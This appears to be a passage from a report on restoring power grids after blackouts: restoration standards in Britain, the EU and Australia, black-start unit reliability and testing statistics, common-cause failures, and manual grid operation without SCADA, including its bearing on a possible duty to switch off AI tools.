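Great Britain specifies the result that restoration must achieve. In 2021 the UK government issued a new Electricity System Restoration Standard, which binds NESO through its licence. According to NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard*, by 31 December 2026 NESO must have "sufficient capability and arrangements" to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of Great Britain's demand within five days. Because the 60% target applies to each of the seven regions, a fast recovery in London cannot make up for a slow one in the north of Scotland.

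This is still a duty to have a capability, and NESO cannot test that capability by shutting down the whole grid. Instead, it uses a probabilistic model to demonstrate compliance, estimating restoration times from assumptions about the grid and the companies involved. Unlike the American rule, this one sets targets that the estimates must meet. When NESO reviewed its preparations in April 2025, it could compare them with the 24-hour and five-day targets, and it found gaps.

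NESO has broken the national target into much smaller tasks. It asked transmission owners whether they could put at least two local restoration plans into action in each region within 2.5 hours of NESO declaring a national power outage. It also asked network companies and black-start contractors whether they could deliver the first block of demand within the same 2.5 hours.

After that, much depends on the interval between blocks. If operators restore N blocks one after another, the last one comes back after

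T = T₀ + (N − 1) × t

where T₀ is the time to the first block and t is the interval. Suppose a region needs 3,000 megawatts to reach its 60% target and restores it in 60 blocks of 50 megawatts, starting after 2.5 hours. With 10 minutes between blocks, it reaches the target after 12.3 hours. With 20 minutes it needs 22.2 hours, and with 25 minutes it takes 27.1 hours and misses the deadline. A real region would grow several islands at once and restore larger blocks as more generators joined, so these figures only illustrate why a few minutes matter.

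NESO found the same sensitivity in its own model. A 10-minute interval in every distribution company's area would cut the time needed to restore 60% of demand by about a third compared with existing capability. All the distribution companies have told NESO they are confident of achieving that interval.

Failed blocks also slow restoration. NESO's model assumes that one block in 20 is rejected because it would make the island unstable. If failures were independent, a region with 60 blocks would expect three and have only a 5% chance of avoiding any. At a rate of one in 100, that chance rises to 55%, and NESO estimates that this improvement would shorten the time to 60% by 24%. Small generators and batteries on local networks make the improvement harder to achieve, because they change how much power a block draws when operators reconnect it.

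NESO could also start more of the grid from generators on the local distribution networks. If each region could count on 1 gigawatt from them, the time to reach 60% would fall by about 21%. With 500 megawatts, it would fall by about 12%. One distribution company has proposed a scheme that could provide more than 1 gigawatt, but NESO does not expect it to be complete before 2028. All of these percentages are measured separately against existing capability, so adding them would overstate the gain.

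### Whether Britain will meet the date

NESO is confident that it will meet the 31 December deadline, and reported in May that it was on track (*Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report*, 2026). It originally aimed to deliver 95% of the necessary capability and arrangements by March 2026, then moved that target to December. The 95% is a judgement of progress across many activities, not a test result.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, noted in its *Assessment of NESO’s performance during Business Plan 2* (2025) a lack of evidence and action to assure it that NESO would comply in time. It judged NESO's performance the following year more favourably. pv magazine's *UK grid connections reform mishandled, regulator finds* (2026) reports that NESO met or exceeded expectations on seven of eight objectives, all except connections reform, which implies that it passed on resilience. Morrisey (2026), NESO's legal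 director, writes in *Reflecting on Ofgem’s assessment of NESO’s performance* that the regulator recognised progress on strengthening the energy system. But Ofgem's *End-scheme assessment of NESO’s BP3 performance* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, so a pass does not certify that the grid could meet the standard in December.

The rule change on switching speed is late. The Grid Code already obliges network companies to reconnect demand quickly enough to support NESO, but it specifies no interval. In May NESO expected a clearer obligation to take effect before the standard did, but by September it was planning to send the final proposal to Ofgem on 11 May 2027. It describes completion by the end of 2026 as ideal but not critical. NESO will therefore rely at first on the companies' assurances that they can meet the 10-minute interval, although the model reaches the target only with that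 interval.

Power stations without a restoration contract also have to be ready, because the black-start units cannot supply the whole country. Under the rules, stations that have signed the main connection agreement should be able to withstand 72 hours without outside power and then restart. By May 2026, the owners of 80% of generating capacity had confirmed that they met all the standard's requirements. NESO's strategy also depends on plans for all seven regions, which should describe how operators move from the first power islands to a connected network. NESO has promised to finish these plans by December, although the Grid Code will not define them until 2027.

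NESO will probably declare compliance on time. It will base the declaration on modelled restoration times, tests of individual generating units and commitments from other companies. Only a real blackout would show whether these are enough to restore 60% of demand within 24 hours.

Dependence on so many other companies has also led to an argument about authority. Scotland's two transmission owners can instruct generators directly while a local restoration plan is running. National Grid Electricity Transmission has to refer much more to NESO. It wants to switch circuits back into service without asking, but it does not want to instruct generators. NESO supports giving it more freedom because waiting for instructions slows the restart. EOP-005-3 has no deadline that would force companies to settle such a question, although the division of authority probably affects restoration time as much as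 some equipment does.

### The European and Australian rules

The European Union's Regulation 2017/2196, the network code on electricity emergency and restoration, is closer to the American approach. It requires transmission system operators to draw up restoration plans and check them by computer simulation at least every five years. Power stations that provide black-start service must prove their capability at least every three years. The regulation sets no deadline for restoring customers' power.

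Great Britain kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU, so its companies have duties of both kinds. One member of the GC0186 working group argued that the regulation requires harmonised restoration procedures and that the proposed regional differences would breach this requirement. During a blackout, a contractor with stations in several areas would have to follow different sets of arrangements from one control room. Other members replied that full harmonisation would require substantial changes to procedures, licences and equipment. NESO considered the benefit very limited and the cost to consumers significant.

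Australia also sets a target, but uses it to decide how much black-start service to buy. Its Reliability Panel sets a System Restart Standard for each section of the main eastern grid, specifying how much supply the restart services should be able to restore, how quickly, and how reliably. The market operator buys services to meet that standard. Like Britain's standard, it is a target for planning and does not guarantee that a real restoration will keep to the timetable.

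Including reliability in the target makes planners account for unit failures. Suppose two services each have an 80% chance of working, and either would be enough. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. If both need the same gas pipeline and it is out, the chance falls to zero. This is a common-cause failure, where one fault disables several supposedly independent backups. EOP-005-3 has no comparable calculation, and a plan with one good unit could pass.

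### Who pays

A black-start unit earns little from the equipment that lets it start without power from the grid. Its owner has to maintain a diesel generator or battery, train staff and run tests for an event that may never happen. The parties that the UK government consulted supported a restoration standard only if it put none of them at a commercial disadvantage, so the arrangement included payment from the start.

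EOP-005-3 requires an agreement between the transmission operator and the black-start unit's owner but does not set the price. In PJM, companies that use the transmission network cover owners' costs through the grid operator's tariff. Britain mostly uses regional competitive tenders, although NESO can negotiate with a single supplier when the need is urgent. NESO buys a full service from stations that can start themselves, and a "top-up" service from stations that cannot but are ready to join an island once power reaches them.

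Black-start payments are small for a large power system. In the early 2020s, they came to roughly tens of millions of dollars a year in PJM and tens of millions of pounds in Great Britain. They cover readiness at selected stations, but not much of what the duty costs network companies and other generators, such as staff time, exercises and longer-lasting backup power. In Britain, power stations without restoration contracts can recover the cost of preparing for 72 hours without outside supply through a separate process.

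Buying black-start capability takes years. NESO opened a tender for the south-west of England and the Midlands in its 2024/25 financial year, for services due to start by August 2027, eight months after the standard takes effect. Another tender, which combines restoration with voltage control and grid stability services, began in spring 2025 for services that will start in late 2029. A government that imposed a restoration duty on a service with no existing black-start providers would probably have to allow several years before anyone could comply.

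## Whether the designated units start when called

Grid operators rarely need a black start, so most of what they know about a unit's reliability comes from tests, and the rest comes from three emergencies. South Australia lost its whole grid in September 2016, Texas came close in February 2021, and Spain and Portugal lost theirs in April 2025. In the 2016 and 2025 blackouts, some contracted units failed or needed more than one attempt to start, and operators restored much of the system using power from neighbouring grids.

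### South Australia, September 2016

On 28 September 2016, a severe storm damaged high-voltage lines in South Australia and the state's grid collapsed. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) had contracts for restart services with two power stations, Quarantine and Mintaro. Both had passed restart tests earlier that year, but each had a separate fault on the day.

Quarantine was supposed to provide starting power for the Torrens Island power station, but it failed when AEMO called on it. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes an estimate from AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) that Torrens Island would probably have got clearance to restart about an hour earlier if Quarantine had worked. Mintaro, the only other unit under contract, also had problems. AEMO did not call on it and, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance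 Report*, would not have done so.

Losing both units caused little delay because South Australia has a transmission link to Victoria, where the grid was still running. Operators began reconnecting customers within three hours. Over the next five hours they reconnected everything they could, about 80 to 90% of the load. Parts of the north stayed without power until their transmission supply returned the next day or later.

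The storm also affected stations outside the restart contracts. InDaily reports that three of ENGIE's generators had problems, and that the company blamed extreme rain, lightning and wind for the trouble at two of them. ENGIE later weatherproofed a transformer terminal box against moisture.

The AER found no specific breach by AEMO in the restoration itself. Even if an operator buys restart services, the units pass their tests, and the operator follows the rules during the blackout, all of those services can still fail.

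### Texas, February 2021

The Texas grid did not collapse completely during the February 2021 freeze, so ERCOT never had to call on its black-start units to restart it. The freeze is still evidence of the conditions those units would have faced. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was out of service in ERCOT's area for more than two consecutive days. That was nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) describes outages, reduced output and failures to start at plants across the region.

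ERCOT kept the grid running by deliberately cutting off customers. These cuts and smaller ones elsewhere in the south-central United States totaled 23,418 megawatts, the largest planned disconnection of customers in American history.

Several of the designated black-start units had outages during the freeze. If the grid had collapsed, operators would have needed those units in the same cold and with the same shortage of gas. Even a unit that ran would have been of limited use if the plant at the other end of its cranking path had frozen instruments or no fuel.

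FERC, NERC and the Regional Entity for Texas later jointly studied the state's black-start units and their fuel supply. The 2025 study of the Eastern and Western Interconnections examined a similar question about extreme cold in the rest of the country. Routine tests are poor evidence of how a unit will perform in those conditions. A gas-fired unit that passes on an October afternoon is drawing on a pipeline at normal pressure, whose electric compressors still have power from the grid.

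### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was a much larger test, and in some respects an easy one. It began at 12:33 Spanish time on a mild, sunny Monday. Rising voltage had made generators disconnect one after another, so operators had no fallen towers or frozen pipes to deal with. France and Morocco still had power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the investigation by a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report on 20 March 2026.

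Spain's operators started restoration from the top down with power from France and Morocco, then worked from the bottom up as well with black starts at certain power stations, Gouverneur (2025) explains in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*. By 15:30 they had eight black-start islands running, according to Power Peak Digest. Bottom-up restarts failed in other areas, including Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones instead, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's final report. Spain's transmission grid was complete again at about 04:00, roughly 15 and a half hours after the collapse.

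Portugal had to begin restoration with its own units because Spain, its only land neighbour, had also lost power. It had black-start contracts with two stations, the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant and the gas-fired plant at Tapada do Outeiro. Both started only after failed attempts, at 16:11 and 17:26 (ENTSO-E, 2025), which was 3 hours 38 minutes and 4 hours 53 minutes after the blackout. PJM requires a black-start unit to start within three hours of the operator's request, so both stations would probably have missed that limit.

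*The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, reports that operators then reconnected customers in steps of about 5 megawatts at first, and later 10 and 30. At 18:36, after Portugal had run on its own electrical islands for less than two and a half hours, a line from Spain brought in outside power. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse. It would presumably have taken longer without the Spanish line, but nobody knows by how much.

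Both of Portugal's designated units eventually started, but failed attempts took hours, during which substation batteries were running down. A useful test record would therefore include the number of attempts and the time to a stable start, as well as the final result.

Power Magazine lists difficulty starting the black-start units as one of several problems the panel blamed for the slow restoration. Telephone and other voice systems failed at distribution companies and generators, although those of the transmission operators kept working. Operators also struggled to keep islands stable because they could not see or control much of the renewable generation connected to those islands.

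Rooftop solar can cause a restoration to fail even after the black-start unit has started correctly. When operators energise a district to add load to an island, solar panels there may detect normal voltage and start generating again. The district then draws less power than expected, or even exports it, and the frequency of a small island rises. The island may collapse a few minutes later. Testing the black-start unit alone would not reveal this problem.

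### Making tests more like an emergency

FERC and NERC staff had asked for more demanding tests years before. In September 2014 they began reviewing the restoration plans, procedures for using black-start units and simulation results of nine companies, which they chose as a representative sample. They also met the companies and watched some of their training exercises. The review was not for enforcement, which may have made the companies more willing to discuss their weak points.

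FERC published the results in 2016. The team found that the plans were mostly thorough and highly detailed. The plans named alternative cranking paths as well as the main ones, and provided for testing the units and training staff under various outage scenarios. Many companies also kept extra staff available so operators could concentrate on the restoration.

However, the team was not satisfied that the required test of a black-start unit went far enough. Energising a bus shows that the generator and its breaker work, but not that the unit can energise the lines, transformers and motors that come next in the plan. The team recommended studying how to extend testing to that equipment under the conditions companies would expect in a real black start.

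It cautioned that an extended test must be practical to run without endangering the live grid, and that tougher requirements might reduce the number of units available in future. Owners already earn little from the service, so an extra test could give a regulator better evidence about the units it covers but may also keep some stations out of the market.

The 2016 review, which came five years before the Texas freeze, also recommended that companies that had not had a blackout consult those that had about severe cold, among other subjects.

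For the follow-up study of black-start availability, published in 2018, FERC and NERC staff again worked with a sample of companies. Some had lost black-start units to retirement over the previous decade but had confirmed that they still had enough for their plans. Companies that had extended their tests, for example by using the black-start unit to start the next generator, found this worthwhile, and the staff encouraged others to consider it. The staff were also concerned about units that relied on gas alone.

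None of this led to a binding requirement to test the next unit. EOP-005-3 still allows a test to end once the black-start unit has energized a bus. It also requires the plan to be revised only for permanent changes to the grid, although the 2016 review had recommended covering any change that would affect the plan for an extended period.

The European panel gave similar advice after a real restart went wrong. It recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, with the generator in different operating modes and with particular kinds of load, such as hydro pumps or batteries. It also recommended testing island operation, in which a unit must hold voltage and frequency steady by itself. According to Digital Substation, the panel also called for a new test after any significant change to a station's automatic voltage regulator or protection.

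EU law already sets the three-year interval, so the proposal would change the content of the test more than its frequency. An island test would show whether the governor could handle the first block of customers. The panel also proposed joint training at least every three years for transmission companies, distribution companies and important grid users. All these recommendations are voluntary, according to Power Magazine, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

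### What a clean test record can prove

A unit that has passed all ten of its tests may still be fairly unreliable. If a unit fails each test with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing all ten is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 5% when p is 26%. Ten successes in ten tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%.

For n successes and no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

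p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The next table uses this formula to show how many successes a company would need to rule out lower failure rates, and how long that would take with one test every three years.

| Failure rate to rule out | Successful tests needed, with no failures | Years at one test every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 87 |
| 5% | 59 | 177 |
| 1% | 299 | 897 |

A single failure in ten tests weakens the record considerably, raising the upper limit from 26% to about 39%. Ten tests also take 30 years, and in that time the owner will probably have replaced the control system, the starting diesel and most of the staff, so the early results describe a substantially different station.

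Operators can learn faster by pooling results. A fleet of 30 units, each tested every three years, produces ten results a year, so 59 successes in a row would take about six years. But pooled results measure the average unit, so one bad unit could go unnoticed among 29 good ones. That unit might be the only one that can start a particular region.

Ordinary starts provide some more evidence. A gas turbine that runs only at peak times may start dozens of times a year, and a record of those starts can reveal a weak fuel pump or a faulty sensor. But the grid powers the pumps and controls during ordinary starts, so these starts don't test the starting diesel or the switching that isolates the station.

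Tests have a second purpose, which is to find faults so that someone can repair them. Here their frequency matters more than the length of the record. If hidden faults occur at random and nobody notices them until the next test, the average chance that the unit is out of order is roughly

U = T / (2 × M)

where T is the time between tests and M is the average time before a hidden fault develops. The 2 is there because a fault that appears at a random moment lasts, on average, for half the interval. With one hidden fault every 30 years and a test every three, the unit is unavailable about 5% of the time. Testing it every year would reduce this to 1.7%. A short monthly run of the diesel engine may therefore do more for readiness than another full black-start test every few years, as long as the diesel is where the faults usually occur.

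These figures also apply only to the conditions of the tests, and more tests under the same conditions will not change that. If all ten took place in mild weather, with full fuel tanks, rested staff and working telephones, the upper limit of 26% applies only to such days. The unit could pass all ten and still be certain to fail at −15°C because a water line freezes. Such tests check only the machine, but in an emergency the station may also lack fuel, a usable road or the person who knows how to start the unit.

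Conditions other than weather also matter. In Iberia, several bottom-up restarts failed despite sunshine and an undamaged network. The unfamiliar conditions were the scale of the blackout, uncontrolled solar generation and the loss of voice communication. Moving a company's tests to January would not have reproduced any of these.

### Backups that fail together

Operators can compensate for unreliable units by having several. If three units each start 90% of the time and fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so a plan with three mediocre units can look better than one with a single excellent unit.

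The result depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, such as a loss of gas pressure, that disables all three at once. The chance of having no working unit is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

or about one in twenty. The risk is 51 times as high, although no individual test result needs to have changed.

In this situation, adding a fourth unit of the same kind lowers the chance of total failure only from 5.10% to 5.01%. Halving the chance of the common cause lowers it to about 2.6% with just three units. A government that wants a more reliable restart should therefore look for causes of failure that its units share before it buys more of them.

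South Australia shows how hard it is to judge from results whether failures are independent. If each of its two contracted stations had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail in only one emergency in a hundred. The faults were separate and could have coincided by chance, but a storm can also cause separate faults at two stations, and the units may have been less reliable than their tests suggested. One event is not enough to distinguish these explanations, especially as people study restarts that went badly more than those that went well.

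After Portugal's blackout, the country's energy regulator, ERSE, ordered the grid operator to contract two more black-start stations from 1 January 2026, the hydroelectric plants at Baixo Sabor and Alqueva, according to AMAN Alliance. They reduce the country's dependence on the gas-fired station and provide extra places from which to build a power island, so they are more useful than a second gas plant on the same pipeline would be.

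Pedro Amaral Jorge, quoted in Lusa (2026), doubts that more black-start stations will necessarily help. He argues that each additional station makes the restoration more complex, and that the grid may fail again while operators are synchronising its parts. His argument is reasonable for large numbers of small islands but weaker against standby units, because operators don't have to start every station under contract. Going from two stations to four also seems modest for a country whose first successful start took more than three and a half hours.

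The same arithmetic applies to an AI-off restoration duty. If three utilities have separate backup procedures but all use the same company's AI model, an order to switch that model off would affect all three at once. Nobody would need to estimate a 5% probability for this common cause, because it is the event the duty is meant for. The regulator could not usefully multiply the three backups' success rates until someone had checked that each backup could work without the model. A utility could rehearse this more easily than a blackout, by switching off its AI tools for a shift while the grid stayed up.

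### What simulation, fuel rules and distance can add

Engineers can reasonably reply that they don't rely on unit tests alone, and that their other measures each cover part of the gap. Simulation can try out far more emergencies than a live test, fuel rules can deal with the pipeline, and units in different places are less likely to fail together.

Simulation is weakest where the data are poor. In Spain, solar installations below 1 megawatt were largely unmonitored, and neither transmission nor distribution companies could control them. If a simulation left them out, it could have shown an island restarting stably in a district where the real island would have collapsed. A grid simulation also won't reveal a flat starter battery unless someone has measured the battery.

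Fuel stored at the station removes the immediate need for a pipeline, and the 2016 review named the ability to run on two fuels as a factor in choosing replacement black-start units. The stored fuel helps only until it runs out. A second fuel also requires more equipment that can fail, so a company would need to test the unit on that fuel and check that the fuel will flow in the cold. The unit also needs cold-weather preparation, because stored fuel does not prevent other failures, such as a frozen pressure sensor.

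Distance has the best record of the three. When bottom-up restarts failed in at least six parts of Spain, neighbouring areas supplied the power to restore them. The link to Victoria did the same for South Australia. In both emergencies, spreading the sources of restart power over a large area kept local failures from becoming much longer blackouts.

Relying on black-start units elsewhere in an area works only if the cause of the blackout does not affect the whole area. The cold of February 2021 covered all of Texas and reached well into neighbouring states. Texas also has only limited connections to neighbouring grids, so after a complete collapse its operators would have had to rely mostly on units that had just been through the same freeze.

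## Running and restoring systems without control-room computers

Once a black-start unit is running, operators normally follow the rest of the restart on SCADA screens, which a cyberattack or a long power cut could disable. In autumn 2016, staff from FERC, NERC and the Regional Entities began asking utilities what they would do without those screens. FERC published the results on 9 June 2017 as *Planning Restoration Absent SCADA or EMS*. One reason for the study was a cyberattack in December 2015 on three Ukrainian electricity distributors, whose staff had to restore supply by hand.

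The study is the closest existing evidence on operating without AI, because it is about how much of a restart people could manage after losing software they use every day.

### Eight companies, five scenarios

The study team approached eight companies with major responsibilities for the high-voltage grid, and all eight agreed to take part. They came from different regions and used SCADA, an EMS or shared grid data in their daily work. The team looked for companies that had been through blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters, and that it considered competent in the subject, because it hoped to learn from them. The eight are therefore a good source of ideas but probably better prepared than the average utility.

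The team read restoration plans, backup procedures and the results of earlier drills, then visited every company. It promised not to identify the companies in the published findings so that staff could speak openly.

Each discussion assumed that a blackout and a loss of control-room systems had happened together. The team worked through five versions:

- SCADA still runs, but some substations have stopped reporting because their remote terminals or communications have failed.
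- SCADA still runs, but a slow start to the restoration has let substation batteries go flat across the network, so most terminals are dead.
- The whole SCADA system or EMS is offline.
- The link that control centres use to exchange live data with one another is down.
- The control system of a generator needed for the restoration has failed.

All eight companies said they could still carry out their restoration plans, though they would need more time and more people. The plans would stay much the same because they depend on which lines and stations have survived. Field staff would do by hand what SCADA normally does. One of the eight already did not use SCADA for its restoration steps.

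FERC and its partners did not estimate the delay. The companies expected a full restoration to take more than a day even with SCADA. Reconnecting a block of customers by telephone occupies the transmission operator, a substation worker and a power station's control room, and a few extra minutes per block add up. In the earlier British example, increasing the time per block from 10 to 25 minutes lengthened the restoration from 12.3 to 27.1 hours. It is unknown whether manual work would slow a real restoration by that much.

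### Why the first hours need so little software

Most of the early work happens inside power stations. Staff can start a Blackstart Resource from the plant's own controls, and the eight companies said the next units to be started can also be started this way. At one company, plant staff would start the Blackstart Resource without an order if the control centre could not reach them. They would bring it up to speed and keep it disconnected until the transmission operator told them to energise the cranking path.

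The power stations also control the frequency. In a new island, the black-start unit normally runs in isochronous mode, in which its governor adjusts the supply of fuel, steam or water until the frequency returns to its target. Under the droop setting described earlier, a 5% block of load leaves the frequency 0.15 hertz low. An isochronous unit removes that error if it has spare capacity. Plant staff read the frequency from their own instruments and report it to the control centre by telephone.

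This arrangement depends heavily on one generator's digital controller, which a cyberattack could also disable. The companies told the team that another generator in the island would take over. If the affected unit could not run at all, they would build from a different island, because all their plans include several islands.

Engineers also do much of the calculation in advance. They run load-flow studies, which are steady-state simulations, for each step on the main restoration paths and on alternative paths where feasible. Several companies would compare those results with the readings that field staff telephone in. A voltage far from the predicted value would be a sign that something on the path was wrong.

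The control room's most advanced programs would not have helped at this stage anyway, because they need a live network to analyse as well as SCADA data. A state estimator calculates the voltage at every point on the network from a model and live measurements. Real-time contingency analysis then predicts what would happen if a line or generator failed. The companies could also do without the data link between control centres, because transmission operators don't use it to carry out restoration steps.

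### What becomes hard as the islands grow

Operators need those programs again when they join large islands and reconnect to their neighbours. Power can then take many routes, and losing one line can overload another far away. A network with 400 lines and transformers in total has 400 single failures to check and 79,800 possible pairs of failures. A computer can repeat the single-failure checks every few minutes, but support staff with a marked-up map can examine only the few failures that worry them most.

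Collecting the data by telephone is also hard. If 60 substations each report every half hour and each call takes two minutes, the 120 calls an hour would keep four people on the telephone without a break. Some readings would still be half an hour old, and by then the operators might have connected several more blocks of load. SCADA normally collects the same readings every few seconds.

Some companies planned to feed readings from the field into a power-flow program on a separate computer. One hoped to refresh its model every few hours. Another was developing a state estimator that used phasor measurement units, which record precisely timed voltages and currents and send them over a system separate from SCADA. The study team thought that setting up offline tools by hand might become less feasible late in a restoration, when operators would need them most.

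*Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), from the US military's research agency, DARPA, is more pessimistic. It describes utilities that lose SCADA or EMS as spending weeks building models of tens of thousands of grid nodes by hand, from incomplete data. The two accounts may describe different jobs. Updating a saved model with a few dozen new voltages is much quicker than building one from nothing, so a company that keeps a current copy outside its control system has much less work to do. A prototype developed at Carnegie Mellon University can, according to DARPA, build real-time grid models in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop, although somebody would still have to collect the readings.

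Operators can also leave the islands separate for longer, so that a second failure would black out one island instead of the whole region. The companies told FERC's team that they might do this if SCADA was still out, or if nobody could be sure that the cause of a cyberattack was gone. But separate islands cannot share reserves, so each needs enough of its own.

### Telephones, crews and batteries

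The study team made five recommendations, which it considered appropriate for every company responsible for restoring a grid. None of them is binding.

| Recommendation | Why it matters without SCADA | What some companies already did |
|---|---|---|
| Check that backup communications can carry the extra traffic, and practise with them | Operators give every instruction and receive every reading by voice | Owned their wireless systems; stored emergency numbers in satellite phones |
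| Plan for the extra staff, including their food, shelter and transport | Substations need people both to switch and to take readings | Kept lists of whom to call out; trained line and construction crews to take readings |
| Extend backup power at the most important substations | Batteries are typically sized for at least eight hours, and restoration will take longer | Installed generators with stored fuel along the restoration paths |
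| Prepare other analysis tools | The state estimator and contingency analysis stop working | Kept offline models and spreadsheets for tracking reserves |
| Practise restoration without SCADA or EMS | Most of the eight had never done so | Ran drills with substation checklists and forms for meter readings |

Communications come first because the telephone replaces the control system. The companies expected ordinary mobile networks to overload in a large emergency. All of them had satellite phones or something similar, but the delay on the line makes conversation harder, and some companies worried that too many users would compete for limited capacity. Most wanted to own their backup equipment so they would not depend on an outside supplier during a crisis.

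Much of the control-room work would go back to paper. Some companies appoint "pinners", who mark live lines and open breakers on a wall diagram with coloured pins. Others add a scribe to log each step, or a "communicator" to sort the incoming readings before they reach the operator. The team suggested keeping a laminated copy of the spreadsheet that tracks each island's reserves, in case the office computers fail as well.

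Getting people to the substations may take longer than the switching. Most of the companies expected heavy traffic during a blackout, and one had arranged for helicopters. After a skilled crew had done the switching at a substation, some companies would leave a less specialised person there to take readings so that the crew could move on.

Substations often have a cot or two, but generally not enough food, water or toilets for a long stay, and nearby hotels may have no power. The backup generators also need fuel deliveries. One company warned that even a priority fuel contract is useless if the depot needs electricity to pump fuel into its trucks or open the garage where they are parked.

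### How much the study proves

The main weakness of the finding is that most of the companies had not rehearsed what they said they could do. They had trained operators to cope with losing SCADA during normal operation, but most had not practiced this in their restoration exercises. The few that had done so by 2016 ran into practical problems and wanted security escorts for field staff, refresher training for people who don't normally read substation meters, and better forms for recording the readings.

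FERC's team checked documents and questioned staff on site, which gives better evidence than a questionnaire, but it did not watch anyone restart a grid. The companies had volunteered, and the team had picked them partly for their competence. The evidence is also nine years old. A crew that could run a substation by hand in 2017 may have retired since, and the substation may have new digital equipment.

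The companies also planned to keep using many of their computer systems, including spreadsheets, digital relays, electronic logs, power-flow software and messaging systems. All the companies expected IT teams to be repairing SCADA during the restoration. Someone would have to check each of these tools for AI before the plans could count as preparation for operating without it. An order to shut down AI might also last much longer than a SCADA repair.

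### What people have tried since

The most realistic trials took place on Plum Island, a government-owned island off Long Island, New York. DARPA ran seven exercises there and in the laboratory between 2017 and October 2020, under its Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) programme. The programme aimed to restore electricity within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider.

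Sobczak (2018) watched part of the November 2018 exercise and described it in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*. The organisers assumed that large parts of the American grid had been without power for a month and that every backup battery was drained. Staff from real utilities joined the researchers to run two fictional companies with live 13.2-kilovolt lines, while a team of attackers tried to stop them. CyberScoop reported that the two companies had to restart their networks one substation at a time and then synchronise them.

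One of the companies also had orders to keep a particular building supplied, whatever else happened. Its staff assumed they could not trust their computers, so they went into "manual mode" and sent workers out to throw the switches. They restored power to the building and its substation. This demonstrated in practice what the eight companies had only described to FERC.

Plum Island is small, however, roughly the size of Central Park, so nobody had to drive for two hours through a blacked-out city to reach a breaker. The low voltage also removed one of the main dangers of a cranking path, excess reactive power. The reactive power a line supplies rises roughly with the square of its voltage, so a 13.2-kilovolt line supplies only about a hundredth as much per mile as a 138-kilovolt line.

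The trials were more valuable for exposing mistakes. In the Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*, Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test network, said that some of the tools relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real restoration. A paper plan could easily contain similar assumptions.

By the last exercise, which ran for five days, the scenario included three fictional utilities, and volunteers from real utilities and the National Guard operated the tools themselves. Twelve private companies had sent teams over two years. DARPA nevertheless listed the need to fall back on manual procedures among the unsolved problems.

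One sensor tested on the island would cause difficulty after an AI shutdown. It picks up the radio emissions of a SCADA device and uses machine learning to check whether the device is running its normal software. In the final exercise it sent alerts to the restoration teams. If a utility relied on such a sensor to decide which substations to trust, and the shutdown order covered all machine learning, its engineers would need another way to decide.

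GridEx reaches many more organisations, but it tests how they respond to a simulated attack using their own emergency plans. NERC's information-sharing centre runs the exercise every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, up 48% from 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA, 2025). RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) lists a sporting event, drones and military threats among the scenario's elements.

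NERC published the lessons from the exercise in March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces several of the recommendations, including better communication between reliability coordinators and the industry's national coordinating council in a large emergency. An exercise of this kind can show that two organisations don't know whom to call, but it gives much less evidence about whether a crew could restore a substation without SCADA.

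Control-room systems also fail in ordinary operation. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 220 such failures in three years, with a median length of about an hour. None caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply. The annual number fell from 88 to 58, though a change in the reporting rules probably explains part of this. But SCADA failures rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020.

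These figures are reassuring about short failures on a healthy grid, when most equipment can stay as it is until the screens work again. They don't cover a restart, when operators have to change something every few minutes. NERC recommended drills and real-life practice in restoring the grid without an EMS, four years after FERC's team had recommended much the same.

Operators get less practice at handling failures because the systems are so reliable. ReliabilityFirst, one of the Regional Entities, gives a run-time of 99.99% in *Situational Awareness*. That leaves about 53 minutes of downtime a year, so an operator might go years without having to work through a failure.

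### Ukraine, Norsk Hydro and Brussels Airport

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors in western Ukraine and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to ICS-CERT, the US government team that dealt with attacks on industrial control systems. The distributors sent workers to the substations and restored power by hand within hours, as Sobczak recounts.

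Customers got their power back long before the companies recovered. Two months later, ICS-CERT reported that all the affected distributors were still operating under constraints. The Ukrainian case is evidence that people can run local networks for weeks without their full control systems, at least after a limited attack.

The Ukrainian restoration is weaker evidence about a black start, because the country's power stations and high-voltage grid kept running. The crews were connecting customers to a strong supply and did not have to build an island, hold its frequency or find cranking power for a dead station.

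Manual operation can also keep a factory going, usually with less output. On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, and the company switched many plants to manual procedures. A week later, its smelters were running close to normal. The division that makes shaped aluminium products was at 70 to 80% of its usual output, but one unit within it, which supplies the building industry, had almost stopped. Hydro estimated that the first week cost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner (around $40 million), mostly from lost sales in that division.

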